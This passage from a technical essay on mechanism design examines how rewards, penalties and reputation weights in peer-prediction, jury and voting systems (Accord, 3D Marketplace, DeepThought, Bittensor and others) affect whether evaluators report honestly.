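2. An evaluator of quality x who examines the objects then expects T × x × (1 + x*) / 2.
3. Someone of quality x* should just cover her cost, so T × x* × (1 + x*) / 2 = c.

This gives payments of plus and minus

T = 2c / (x*² + x*)

To admit evaluators who are right at least 80% of the time, the requester sets x* at 0.6, which makes T about 2.08c. Evaluators who do the work can then expect the following:

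| Accuracy | Expected payment | Payment minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33c | −0.67c |
| 70% | 0.67c | −0.33c |
| 80% | 1.00c | 0 |
| 90% | 1.33c | 0.33c |
| 100% | 1.67c | 0.67c |

Weak evaluators could still accept and guess, because guessing earns zero on average, the same as passing. The requester can prevent this by making the penalty slightly larger than the reward, so that guessing loses money on average.

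Penalties also make the work much cheaper. The participants' average accuracy is 90%, and the requester pays them about 1.3c each on average. If she couldn't impose penalties but could admit only people who are at least 80% accurate, she would need to offer a bonus of 4.17c for a match to make examining the objects more profitable than guessing. Guessing would win that bonus half the time, so she would in effect pay every participant 2.08c for nothing, and her average cost would rise to 3.4c. Witkowski and colleagues report that going without penalties multiplies the cost by between 2 and 5, depending on the quality the requester demands. They also find that she doesn't need to be able to identify good evaluators, because with suitable penalties evaluators select themselves at the same expected cost.

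This works only if evaluators know how accurate they are. Overconfident evaluators will accept and lose money, and the requester will receive their poor judgments. Penalties also do not stop evaluators from all agreeing to choose the object listed first, since evaluators whose answers always match never pay a fine.

The requester must also be able to collect the fines. If she can't, she may be able to deduct reputation instead. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent loses more reputation for an invalid report than it gains for a valid one.

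### Penalties for disagreeing with a majority

The same calculation works with a majority as the reference. If the participants are right 90% of the time on average and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right on 99% of tasks, so we can treat the majority as always right. An evaluator of quality x then expects Tx, and an evaluator at the cutoff x* breaks even if T = c / x*, which is 1.67c for x* = 0.6.

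| Reference | Payment for a match | Payment for a mismatch | Spread | Average expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, with penalties | 2.08c | −2.08c | 4.17c | 1.33c |
| Near-perfect majority, with penalties | 1.67c | −1.67c | 3.33c | 1.33c |
| One peer, bonus only | 4.17c | 0 | 4.17c | 3.42c |
| Near-perfect majority, bonus only | 3.33c | 0 | 3.33c | 3.00c |

Using the majority as the reference allows a smaller spread, the difference between the payments for a match and a mismatch, but with penalties it doesn't reduce the average payment. With either reference, an evaluator's expected payment is proportional to her quality and must equal c for the weakest participant, so changing the reference doesn't change anyone's expected payment. The majority does make pay less risky. For an evaluator with 90% accuracy, the standard deviation falls from 1.6c to 1.0c.

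Comparing workers with the majority also saves the requester money if she can pay only bonuses. *Learning to Incentivize* proves a similar result for workers who are equally accurate but have different costs of effort. In a large enough group, comparing each worker with the majority of the others requires a smaller bonus and a lower total payment than comparing the worker with one peer.

Online courts collect penalties from deposits that jurors pay in advance. In *Accord*, Schuh (2026) describes such a court for Solana, a blockchain on which programs can hold and release money. The design builds on Vitalik Buterin's SchellingCoin, in which voters in the majority gain a percentage of their holdings and those in the minority lose the same percentage.

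In Schuh's example, a client and a freelance developer disagree about whether the developer delivered the work. Three jurors each deposit at least 1,000 units of a currency. If they split two to one, the juror in the minority loses 200 units, and each juror in the majority receives a share of that penalty and a fee of about $7.

Suppose one unit is worth a dollar, the majority divides the whole penalty equally, and each juror on a unanimous jury receives $5. Suppose also that both verdicts are equally likely beforehand, honest jurors are right 80% of the time, and nobody appeals. An honest juror has a 52% chance of earning $5, a 32% chance of earning $107 and a 16% chance of losing $200, so she earns about $5 on average. A juror who tosses a coin while the other two are honest loses about $32 on average. The penalty strongly discourages guessing, even though the requester pays only the small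 fees.

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach analyse a similar rule, in which the majority shares a fixed award and the minority shares a fixed loss. They prove that if the loss is at least as large as the award, there is no equilibrium in which some jurors lean towards one verdict and others towards the opposite one. With an award alone, a juror who joins a large majority receives a smaller share. The loss gives jurors a reason to join anyway, because a lone dissenter would bear all of it. This makes the jurors' behaviour easier to predict, but they may all lean towards the wrong verdict.

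In *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, Beccuti and Schneider (2026) study paid representatives who vote on proposals in a blockchain community. Their main rule divides a fixed budget among the winning voters if they include a majority of the representatives, and the losers pay nothing. They leave open whether to penalise the losers. They note that penalties could change how much effort representatives make, but that a designer must also consider whether representatives would still take part and vote sincerely.

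Beccuti and Schneider use "sincere voting" to mean voting for the answer that seems more likely, which can differ from reporting one's signal. In the running example, a sincere voter says "sound" after either reading. Beccuti and Schneider also prove that no rule, with or without penalties, can make sincere voting strictly better for a well-informed representative if all the others vote for the more likely answer whatever they read. The reason is the same as with a peer who always says "sound".

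### Punishing one answer more than the other

Honest evaluators in the running example are wrong on 69% of the items they call defective. A requester annoyed by these false alarms may want to penalise them heavily. Suppose that a match on either answer initially earns one dollar and a mismatch on either costs one dollar. The table shows the effect of changing one of these four amounts when the peer is honest.

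| Change | Reporting threshold | Average pay for honesty | Average pay for always saying "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | $0.36 | $0.48 |
| Penalty of $3 for a mismatched "defective" | 0.67 | $0.04 | $0.48 |
| Reward of $4 for a matched "defective" | 0.29 | $0.66 | $0.48 |
| Penalty of $4 for a mismatched "sound" | 0.29 | −$0.12 | −$0.30 |

The larger penalty for false alarms makes an existing problem worse. After a "defective" reading, an evaluator now expects to lose $1.46 if she reports it and to gain 23 cents if she says "sound". She would report the defect only if more than about 47% of all items were defective, or more than a third if the reference were a near-perfect majority. The requester therefore stops receiving reports of real defects as well as false alarms.

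A reward of four dollars for matched "defective" reports has the opposite effect. The threshold is then 0.29, which is in the safe range for both a single honest peer and a large honest majority, so an honest report earns the most in both cases.

Lowering the penalty for a mismatched "defective" can also make honesty pay best. Against a single peer, the penalty must be below 25 cents if the other three amounts stay at one dollar. Against a majority of five or more, even removing the penalty isn't enough, because the threshold only falls to 0.33.

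A penalty of four dollars for missed defects has the same threshold as the four-dollar reward. But honest evaluators lose 12 cents per item on average, so they will decline the work if they can. The requester can fix this by adding 30 cents to every payment. An honest evaluator then earns 18 cents on average, while someone who always says "sound" earns nothing.

### A design that penalises failed criticism

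Despite this risk, a designer may want to penalize unfounded criticism heavily, for instance because people might use it to damage rivals. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) takes this approach in its design for MagMell, a network on which researchers would publish papers and assess them afterwards. Prost has specified the system and simulated parts of it, but hasn't built it.

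A reader who endorses or criticises a paper stakes some of her reputation. The system records a forecast of how well the paper will do, then measures how much recognition, such as citations, it receives from independent readers. An endorsement succeeds if the paper does better than forecast, and a criticism succeeds if it does worse. The reader gains or loses up to 30% of her stake in proportion to the gap, except that she loses 1.5 times as much for a failed criticism.

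Suppose she stakes 100 points and the gap is 0.4 out of a maximum of 1. She earns 12 points for a successful endorsement or criticism. She loses 12 points for a failed endorsement and 18 for a failed criticism.

Prost proves that a risk-neutral reader will endorse a paper only if she expects it to beat the forecast, and will criticise it only if her expected shortfall is more than 1.5 times her expected excess. If the paper will either beat or miss the forecast by the same amount, she will criticise it only if she is more than 60% sure that it will miss. If she is between 50% and 60% sure, her best choice is to say nothing.

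This penalty is less harmful than the three-dollar penalty above because the forecast keeps the more common outcome from having an advantage. In the running example, a similar correction is to use the Peer Truth Serum and subtract one dollar from every payment, so that uninformed reports earn nothing on average. An evaluator who has read "defective" then expects to earn 48 cents by reporting it. If the requester multiplies the penalty for mistaken "defective" reports by 1.5, the evaluator still expects to earn 17 cents. If the requester doubles the penalty, the evaluator expects to lose 14 cents. She would expect to lose 17 cents by reporting "sound", so she does best to pass.

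Prost's proof concerns one reader who takes the paper's eventual reception as given. In the real network, that reception would depend on what other readers do, and Prost says that the result doesn't make honest assessment an equilibrium. The proof also doesn't account for risk aversion or the inconvenience of having reputation locked up until the system settles the assessment, which could take a year or two.

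Prost examined these two factors in a simulation where locking up the stake cost a reader 5% of it. The table shows how the share of clearly overrated papers that readers criticised varied with the cost of a failed criticism relative to a failed endorsement.

| Reader | Same cost | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 42% | 39% | 36% |
| Strongly risk averse | 19% | 15% | 13% |
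| Feels losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains | 19% | 18% | 16% |

The extra penalty reduced criticism less than risk aversion did, and the loss from locking up the stake reduced it more than either. When Prost removed that loss and set the same penalty for both kinds of failure, risk-neutral readers criticised 87% of the overrated papers, but their criticisms were right less often (75% instead of 92%). Prost warns that established researchers can more easily bear a loss of reputation, so they might make most of the criticisms. One proposed remedy is to let members with less reputation make two criticisms a year with limited losses.

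A second simulation, with 1,500 authors who also read and assess papers, revealed a more basic problem. The system returns a stake without gain or loss if fewer than ten independent readers have looked at the paper. Under the standard settings, this and the other conditions for settlement left 98% of honest criticisms unsettled, compared with 51% of honest endorsements. Across all the variants Prost tried, the figure for criticisms ranged from 81% to 98%. By the time of settlement, criticised papers had averaged 1.4 independent readers, compared with 79 for endorsed papers.

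When Prost prevented criticism from affecting a paper's visibility, 97% of criticisms still went unsettled. Criticism driving readers away therefore does not seem to be the main reason there is too little evidence to judge it. The ranking already shows weak papers to few people, and the system counts only readers from outside the critic's own research community.

Asking everybody to devote 15% of their reading to criticised papers reduced the unsettled share to 81% and made honest criticism profitable. But it took attention away from other papers, and the correlation between authors' ranks and the quality of their work fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Prost suggests that randomly chosen panels might provide the evidence while taking less attention from other papers, but hasn't tested this.

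Real readers would probably respond to these returns, but the simulated ones followed fixed strategies. If only 2% of criticisms are settled and a success earns at most 30% of the stake, a critic can expect to gain at most 0.6% of the stake, far less than the 5% it cost to lock it up in the first simulation. Even if 19% of criticisms are settled, she can expect at most 5.7%. Under these assumptions, the lack of evidence discourages criticism far more than the larger penalty does.

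### Evaluators who dislike or seek risk

Penalties also matter more to people who dislike risk. The honest juror in the Accord example earns $5 on average, but her payment has a standard deviation of about $100, so she may well decline to serve. If she serves, her attitude to risk may also influence what she reports.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* proposes a stronger standard of honesty called stochastically dominant truthfulness. If her peer is honest, an honest evaluator must be at least as likely to earn any given amount or more as she would be with any other strategy. Honesty is then a best choice for everyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk.

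Output agreement meets this standard if an evaluator's own reading is always the most likely report from her peer. Output agreement has only two possible payments, so every evaluator wants to maximise the chance of the higher one. Adding a penalty that is the same for both answers doesn't change this incentive, although it may affect who takes part.

Payments that depend on the answer can fail the test. Under the contract that pays four dollars for a matched "defective" report, pays one dollar for a matched "sound" report and charges one dollar for any mismatch, honest reports earn the most on average. But an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid a fine will say "sound" even after a "defective" reading, because this lowers her risk of a fine from 61.5% to 38.5%. An evaluator who badly wants the four dollars will say "defective" even after a "sound" reading.

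A contest can create the second kind of evaluator. Xu and colleagues point out that if only the highest scorer wins a prize, people may misreport to make their scores more variable, since an average score wins nothing.

The Peer Truth Serum has the same weakness. In the running example, honest evaluators receive its highest payment on 10% of items, while someone who always says "defective" receives it on 26%. Correlated Agreement can also fail the test. If two evaluators share only two items and the requester uses each item once for the reward and once for the deduction, an honest evaluator has about a 5% chance of the lowest possible score, while an evaluator who gives both items the same answer never receives it.

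The requester can restore the guarantee with the lottery tickets that Miller and colleagues suggested for risk-averse evaluators, which convert each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. With the Peer Truth Serum, a match on "defective" would win the prize for certain, a match on "sound" would win it with probability 0.35, and a mismatch would never win. After a "defective" reading, the evaluator has a 38% chance of the prize if she reports honestly and 22% if she says "sound". After a "sound" reading, she has a 28% chance if she reports honestly and 22% if she says "defective". Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because there are again only two possible payments.

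Lotteries make pay depend more on luck. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* measures this by sensitivity, the rate at which the expected score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. If the requester adds up an evaluator's agreement over 100 items and then holds a single lottery, sensitivity falls to a tenth of its original value. Holding a separate lottery for each item and averaging the results avoids much of this loss. Even so, the Peer Truth Serum needs a wide range of payments when one answer is rare, which makes its lotteries less sensitive.

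The same paper introduces a rule called enforced agreement, which pays the same amount for every match with a peer and doesn't need lotteries. The requester decides in advance how many "defective" reports each evaluator should have, say 26 out of 100. If an evaluator submits fewer, the requester changes randomly chosen "sound" reports to "defective" before counting matches, and does the reverse if there are too many. Someone who always says "sound" will have 26 reports changed at random and match an honest peer on 61.5% of items on average. An honest evaluator who happens to read "defective" exactly 26 times will match that peer on 68%.

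With two possible answers and positively correlated readings, enforced agreement meets the stronger standard for any target number, though a badly chosen target weakens the incentive. The requester can therefore safely pay a fixed bonus to everyone who scores above a set level. Under many other rules, such a bonus would encourage risky misreporting. In simulations with 50 evaluators and 500 items, enforced agreement with this kind of bonus produced the same effort for less money than any other rule tested. With three or more possible answers, enforced agreement no longer meets the stronger standard. Honesty can still earn the most on average, but only if the requester knows or can accurately estimate how evaluators' readings are related.

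## Weighting the majority by reputation

In the majorities so far, each evaluator had one vote. A requester who records past votes can instead compute a reputation weight for each evaluator and multiply her next vote by it. The verdict is then the answer with the larger total weight. This makes better use of good evaluators but also gives them more influence over everyone else's pay.

### The best weights

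Suppose half of all items are defective. Anna is right 90% of the time, and each of four other evaluators is right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right on 79% of items, so the requester would do better to ask only Anna.

The best weights follow from Bayes' rule. If errors are independent, a "defective" vote from an evaluator with accuracy a multiplies the odds of a defect by a/(1 − a), and a "sound" vote divides the odds by the same number. Since multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, the most accurate verdict comes from giving each evaluator the weight

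log(a / (1 − a))

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). With natural logarithms, Anna's weight is 2.20 and each of the other four evaluators' is 0.41. Together the four have only 1.62, so the verdict is always Anna's and is right 90% of the time. It would take six such evaluators to overrule her.

The formula assumes that both answers are equally common. If 10% of items are defective, the requester should add log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, to the total for "defective". In this example, that exactly cancels Anna's vote when she says "defective", so the other four decide the verdict. The verdict is right on 92.7% of items, compared with 90% for Anna alone.

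In practice, the requester has to estimate accuracies from past items. If she uses each evaluator's share of correct answers as the estimate, anyone with a perfect record gets an infinite weight. An evaluator who is right 60% of the time has an 8% chance of getting her first five items right, and if she does, she would overrule everybody else. Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a more cautious weight for short records, the estimated accuracy minus one half. But this weight can't take full advantage of one outstanding evaluator. Someone who is right 99.9% of the time should outweigh 17 people who are right 60% of the time, but with the cautious weights five of them can overrule her.

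The RepVote rule in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* avoids extreme estimates by starting each agent with an imaginary record of two valid reports and one invalid one. Five valid reports then raise its estimated reliability from 0.67 to 0.875 instead of to 1. RepVote counts only reports that somebody has verified, so it needs a source of truth.

A weighted majority can go wrong when voters make the same mistakes. Suppose Anna votes alongside six people who are each right 60% of the time but always misread the same items. The six together are no more accurate than any one of them, but their combined weight of 2.43 exceeds Anna's, so the verdict is right on only 60% of items. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a real example of shared errors. A simple majority of 15 language models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%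 correctly. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

### Who judges the expert

In the earlier example of Anna and the four weaker evaluators, half of all items are defective. If the requester pays each evaluator one dollar for matching the leave-one-out majority, Anna is compared with the majority of the four weaker evaluators, which is right only 65% of the time. Each weaker evaluator is in effect compared with Anna, because she outweighs the other three combined.

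| Reference | Anna matches | Each of the others matches |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 90% | 60% |
| Equal votes of the others | 62% | 55% |
| Weighted votes of the others | 62% | 58% |

Honesty is still an equilibrium, since everyone matches their reference more than half the time after either reading. The weights also give the weaker evaluators more reason to work, because examining an item earns them 8 cents more than guessing, up from 5 cents with equal votes. But the weights don't change Anna's incentive, because her weight doesn't affect her reference. Her effort is worth 12 cents to her, compared with 40 cents under an answer key.

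If examining an item costs 10 cents, the weaker evaluators will guess instead. Anna's reference is then random, so she has no reason to examine items either. A penalty can have a similar effect. With a reward of $1 and a penalty of $1.50, evaluators need a 60% chance of matching to break even. The weaker evaluators leave, so there is nobody to compare Anna with.

The requester also pays the four weaker evaluators $2.32 per item for votes that never change the verdict. Those votes serve only to check Anna's, and the evaluators can check her badly without losing money. They are paid for predicting her vote, so if they notice that she distrusts a certain supplier, they may earn more by voting against that supplier than by examining the item. If Anna learns that they all do this, she earns the most by doing it too.

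When defects are rare, the payments must also differ between evaluators to make honesty best for everybody. At a 10% base rate, with a plain weighted majority as the reference, the reporting threshold must be between 0.36 and 0.50 for Anna and between 0.16 and 0.21 for the others. Equal votes have the same problem, but the weights widen the gap between the two ranges. The requester can solve this problem by basing each evaluator's rewards on how often that evaluator's reference is "defective". A match on "defective" would then pay Anna $2.62 and the others $5.56.

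A second expert helps a great deal. If another evaluator is also right 90% of the time, each expert's reference is mainly the other expert, and Anna matches it 82% of the time. *WOMAC* (2025) uses this idea in forecasting contests by scoring each forecaster against a combination of other people's forecasts, with more weight on those who were most accurate on other questions. This protects good forecasters from a noisy reference, but it requires some known outcomes to identify who is accurate.

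A requester who doesn't know the outcomes might use agreement to measure accuracy. In *Towards Group Learning* (2022), judges estimate each expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with that expert, and then apply the log-odds formula. If the requester applied the formula directly to the match rates in the table, Anna would get a weight of 0.48 and the others 0.32 each. Three of them could then outvote Anna and the fourth, so the verdict would be the same as a simple majority's and right only 79% of the time. The requester can correct the match rates if she knows how accurate each reference is. Anna's 62% match rate against a reference that is right 65% of the time implies an accuracy of 90%.

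### When a few voters hold most of the weight

Letting an expert decide the verdict made sense in a group of five. In a group of 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority is right about 98% of the time, so letting someone who is right 90% of the time decide would make the verdict less accurate. The log-odds weights avoid this because they let a large group outvote the expert, but cruder weights may not.

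Researchers have studied the same problem in liquid democracy, where people can pass their vote to someone they consider better informed. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) describes a proof by Kahng and others that delegation can concentrate power enough to reduce accuracy, even if people delegate only to more competent voters. The paper then presents a model, described as more realistic, in which extreme concentration doesn't occur. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) reports that delegation is at least as accurate as direct voting when people choose delegates independently and only mildly prefer competent ones.

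Experiments have been less encouraging. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) describes two experiments in which groups chose correctly most often under simple majority voting. Contrary to theoretical predictions, groups were slightly less accurate when members could abstain and much less accurate when they could delegate their votes.

Many online systems weight votes by wealth, which concentrates influence further. UMA is a service whose token holders vote on disputed facts, such as how a prediction market should pay out. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, reports that five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. Schuh cites a case from March 2025 in which one actor with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market. A voter with that much power wins unless at least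 two thirds of the remaining weight opposes her. *SoK* notes that because voters are paid for being in the majority, they may be afraid to vote for the truth if they can see that large holders have backed the wrong answer.

Bittensor is a network where "validators" score the work of AI models. It pays validators for scoring close to a median weighted by stake, the amount of currency each has locked up. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025), who work at the decentralised-AI company FLock.io, analysed data on 64 separate markets in the network from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median market, the richest 1% of accounts held 90% of the stake. Validators' pay was more strongly correlated with their stake (0.80 to 0.95) than with their closeness to the consensus (about 0.50).

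Validators with more stake were also closer to the consensus, partly because a stake-weighted median follows the scores of the largest holders. Lui and Sun propose capping each account's stake at the 88th percentile, which would raise the number of accounts needed to control a typical market.

### The 3D Marketplace

Belikovetsky, Leiba and colleagues (2019), in *3D Marketplace*, describe in unusual detail how to combine a reputation-weighted majority with rewards and penalties. They propose a market for 3D-printing designs, which might have hidden flaws that make a printed part break in use. Testers print a design, try it and vote "valid" or "invalid". If the design passes, buyers can vote on it later as a second check.

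The rule for testers works like this:

1. Each tester deposits at least the amount of the penalty and receives the design.
2. She submits a coded version of her vote that nobody else can read, and reveals the vote after the deadline. If she doesn't vote or doesn't reveal her vote, she pays the penalty.
3. The system weights each vote by the tester's reputation, a number from 0 to 1, multiplied by how many designs she has voted on before.
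4. The final score, FS, is the weighted share of "valid" votes. The design passes if FS is above a quality level q*, fails if FS is below 1 − q*, and otherwise remains undecided.
5. Each tester earns the reward if her vote matches the weighted majority of the other testers, and pays the penalty if it doesn't.

Keeping votes secret until the deadline stops testers from copying one another, and the penalty stops those who find they are in the minority from withdrawing. But voting histories are public, so testers can still try to predict how an influential colleague will vote.

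The weights reward experience more than accuracy. Belikovetsky and colleagues argue that someone with 100 past votes should have ten times as much influence as someone with the same reputation and ten votes. A longer record makes a reputation more reliable without making the person more accurate. Someone who voted on 100 designs by tossing a coin and has a reputation of 0.5 outweighs a tester with ten votes and a perfect record by five to one. The log-odds formula would give the coin-tosser zero weight.

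A tester's reputation depends on how often she agreed with the verdict, with each design counting in proportion to its FS:

reputation = ½ × (sum of ±FS / sum of FS + 1)

The sign is plus if the tester agreed with the verdict and minus if she didn't. This creates a serious problem. FS is high for designs that pass and low for designs that fail, so a tester who always votes "valid" can earn a higher reputation than an honest one. Suppose she votes "valid" on ten designs without testing any, and five pass with an FS of 0.9 while five fail with an FS of 0.1. She gains 4.5 and loses 0.5, out of a total of 5, so her reputation is 0.9. An honest tester who agrees with 80% of both kinds of verdict has an expected reputation of 0.8.

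The designers could fix this by weighting each design by the winning side's share of the vote, which is 0.9 in both cases. The tester who always says "valid" would then have a reputation of 0.5. But if 90% of designs passed, her reputation would return to 0.9 because flawed designs are rare.

Undecided designs also distort reputations, because their FS counts in the denominator but they add nothing to the numerator. A tester who agreed with all ten verdicts on designs with an FS of 0.9 has a reputation of 1. Ten undecided designs with an FS of 0.5 would lower it to 0.82, even though she has not disagreed with any verdict. Such designs could be common. If q* is 0.8 and five testers with equal weights are each right 80% of the time, a valid design passes only if all five approve it, which happens 33% of the time.

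The rule excludes a tester's own vote when calculating her pay but includes it in the verdict that determines her reputation. This makes little difference for most testers. But suppose a tester with 100 past votes works with five newcomers who have four votes each, and all six have a reputation of 0.9. She holds 83% of the weight, so at a q* of 0.8 she decides every verdict alone. Each of her votes counts as agreeing with the majority and raises her reputation, even if all five newcomers disagree and she has to pay the penalty.

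### The marketplace's payments

Belikovetsky and colleagues take their payments from Witkowski and colleagues, whose formula admits only evaluators above a chosen accuracy. They make an algebraic error in adapting it. The original reward is 2C/(x*² + x*), where C is the cost of testing and x* is 2q* − 1. Substituting for x* gives

C / (2q*² − q*)

but the paper prints C/(2q*²). If q* is 0.8, the correct reward is 2.08C and the printed one is 0.78C. With the printed reward, even a tester who always matched the majority would lose money, because a match pays less than the test costs.

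Even the corrected formula works only if neither answer is a safe guess, and "valid" may well be one. Suppose that 10% of designs are flawed and that the weighted majority is almost always right. With a reward and penalty of 2.08C, an honest tester who is right 80% of the time earns 1.25C on average, or 0.25C after costs. Someone who votes "valid" without printing anything earns 1.67C on average and has no costs.

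The marketplace also charges testers the full penalty for not voting, which the original model did not penalize. This prevents people from collecting free designs, but a tester who finds a design too difficult or too expensive to test now does better by guessing.

Tapas, Belikovetsky and colleagues (2022), in *3D Marketplace*, a later conference paper, add an evaluation of the system's performance and costs.

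### DeepThought

Di Gennaro, Italiano and colleagues (2022), in *DeepThought*, let both money and reputation increase a vote's weight. Their system asks people whether statements, such as news stories, are true. It selects voters at random, and each puts up a stake s. Reputation r starts at 1, rises by one when a vote matches the outcome and falls by one when it doesn't. The weight of a vote is

[α√s + (1 − α)s] × √r

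where the designers choose α between 0 and 1. Setting α close to 1 limits the advantage of a large stake. With α at 1, someone who stakes four times as much as another voter with the same reputation has only twice the weight.

Splitting a stake among several accounts increases its total weight, which is a known drawback of using square roots. Reputation partly offsets this because new accounts start with a reputation of 1. A voter with a reputation of 100 has as much weight as 100 new accounts splitting the same stake, though the new accounts would also have to be selected to vote.

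DeepThought counts agreement with "true" and "false" outcomes equally, so it doesn't have the marketplace's problem with FS. A voter who always says "true" gains nothing overall if half of the outcomes are "false". The table compares the weights that voters with three kinds of record would earn, treating agreement with the outcome as accuracy. It assumes equal stakes, the same FS for every design and no upper limit on reputation.

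| Votes that matched the outcome | Log-odds weight | 3D Marketplace | DeepThought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 2.20 | 90 | 9.0 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.41 | 60 | 4.6 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 0.41 | 600 | 14.2 |

Both systems give too little credit for accuracy and too much for experience. If Anna had the first record and her four colleagues each had the second, three colleagues could outvote Anna and the fourth under either system. The verdict would be right on 79% of items, the same as with equal votes.

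In DeepThought, reputation is more useful against voters who try to corrupt the outcome. Di Gennaro and colleagues simulated 20 users voting on 100 true statements. Some users always voted "false", and the rest were honest but sometimes mistaken. They compared DeepThought with ASTRAEA, an earlier system without reputation. Each figure for wrong verdicts is an average over 20 runs.

| Always vote "false" | Accuracy of honest voters | Expected share of correct votes | Wrong verdicts, ASTRAEA | Wrong verdicts, DeepThought |
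|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 60% | 13.9 | 2.1 |
| 35% | 80% | 52% | 36.4 | 5.3 |
| 45% | 80% | 44% | 60.6 | 68.6 |
| 25% | 95% | 71% | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| 35% | 95% | 62% | 12.9 | 0.2 |
| 45% | 95% | 52% | 37.7 | 1.2 |

The third column explains the pattern. When most votes are correct, honest voters win more often, gain reputation and become harder to beat, but the same process favours the attackers when most votes are wrong. In the third row, the number of wrong verdicts under DeepThought ranged from 8 to 99 between runs, depending on which side won the early votes. Under ASTRAEA, it ranged only from 57 to 66.

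The simulated attackers vote "false" from the beginning, so these results don't show how well DeepThought would perform against people who first build a good reputation and then misuse it. In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose a reputation-weighted committee to approve add-ons for AI agents. They report that its accuracy stayed stable with 20–40% of auditors colluding, but their security model relies on the assumption that honest auditors always hold most of the reputation-weighted vote.

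DeepThought also multiplies rewards by √r, so a voter with a reputation of 81 receives nine times as much as a newcomer for the same successful vote and stake. A voter who loses forfeits only her stake, whatever her reputation. Experienced voters can therefore match the outcome less often and still profit, though the multiplier doesn't change which answer pays better. *Decentralised Update Selection with Semi-Strategic Experts* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) multiplies rewards and penalties by the same weight, so experts of every rank break even at the same level of confidence. Its experts vote on software updates, and the system pays them after the chosen update succeeds or fails.

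Only the top-scoring half of DeepThought's voters can earn a reward. Each voter predicts how likely the outcome is to be "true", and scores well if this prediction fits a randomly chosen voter's answer and is close to the average prediction of others who voted the same way. If everybody votes "true" with a prediction of 100%, they all get the highest possible score without reading anything.

### Reputation without heavier votes

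A requester can use people's records without giving anyone a heavier vote. In Schuh's Accord, a larger stake makes a juror more likely to be drawn for a case, but each juror has one vote and no account can hold two seats in the same round. A wealthy juror therefore can't dominate a panel through one account, though she could try to get several accounts drawn.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses reputation to decide how often mistakes are punished. People, programs and language models check the reasoning steps of other language models. A human auditor earns 6 units for a correct vote. A wrong vote costs 8 units with a probability between 20% and 50%, and otherwise costs nothing. The probability is lower for auditors with better reputations.

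Even at the highest probability of punishment, an honest auditor who is wrong 30% of the time earns 3 units per step on average, while one who is always wrong loses 4. Huang and colleagues conclude that honest auditors profit and malicious ones lose. But a lazy auditor would also profit. If votes to approve and reject are correct equally often, an auditor who votes by coin toss earns 1 unit per step on average. If nine steps in ten are sound and the group judges them correctly, an auditor who approves everything earns 5 units, more than the honest auditor.

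## How reputation is earned and lost

A good record is worth money to an evaluator if it gives her votes more weight or brings her larger rewards or more work. Each report then affects both her current payment and her expected future earnings. Reputation is therefore a form of deferred pay, and like immediate pay it can support or undermine honesty.

### Reputation as deferred pay

Suppose that matching the reference today raises an evaluator's income by g on every later item, compared with not matching it. If she values income from each item at a fraction d of income from the item before, the gain is worth

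V = g × d / (1 − d)

If d is 0.99, a gain of one cent per item is worth 99 cents today. Her real spread is today's spread plus V.

When half of all items are defective, reputation strengthens the incentive to evaluate honestly. An honest evaluator matches a large honest majority on 80% of items, while someone who tosses a coin matches it on 50%. If the reputation from a match is worth V more than that from a mismatch, reputation adds 0.3 × V to the value of examining an item. If an examination costs 5 cents, a V of 17 cents covers it even if the requester pays only a flat fee.

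When 10% of items are defective, the same V can make an evaluator hide defects, because it works like an equal reward for both answers. Suppose the requester has set today's payments correctly for a large majority, with $10 for a match on "defective" and $1.11 for a match on "sound". The reporting threshold is then 0.10. Adding V to both rewards moves it towards one half:

t = (1.11 + V) / (11.11 + 2V)

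After a "defective" reading, the evaluator expects the majority to say "defective" with probability 0.308. She reports the defect only if t is lower than that, which requires V to be below $6. With d at 0.99, a gain of just over 6 cents per later item is enough to stop her from reporting the defect. This problem most affects evaluators who plan to stay for years, since they value future income most. The requester can avoid it by making a match on "defective" worth nine times as much future income as a match on "sound", the same ratio as in today's payments.

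Deferred pay also stops working near the end of a career, because V is zero on an evaluator's last item.

Amanatidis and colleagues studied a repeated version of their vote on software updates, in which experts' weights change after each round and their pay changes accordingly. Under mild assumptions about the weights, honest voting is an approximate equilibrium, meaning no expert can gain more than a small percentage by deviating. But the weights depend on whether the chosen update succeeds, not on whether the experts agree.

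### A reputation for accuracy

Even if the requester eventually learns the truth about every item, evaluators who want to look accurate may hide rare findings. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyse an expert who cares only about being thought well informed. An assessor hears the expert's report, later observes the truth, and uses Bayes' rule to update her opinion of the expert's ability. With two possible answers, the condition for honesty is that neither answer is rarer than the expert's average error rate. This is the same condition as under equal rewards, and the running example does not meet it.

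For instance, suppose half of the evaluators are right 90% of the time, the other half are right 70% of the time, and nobody knows who is who. A correct report raises the assessor's belief that an evaluator is one of the better ones from 0.50 to 0.56, and an error lowers it to 0.25. At the 10% base rate of defects, an evaluator whose own reading is "defective" expects this belief to be 0.35 on average if she reports "defective" and 0.47 if she reports "sound".

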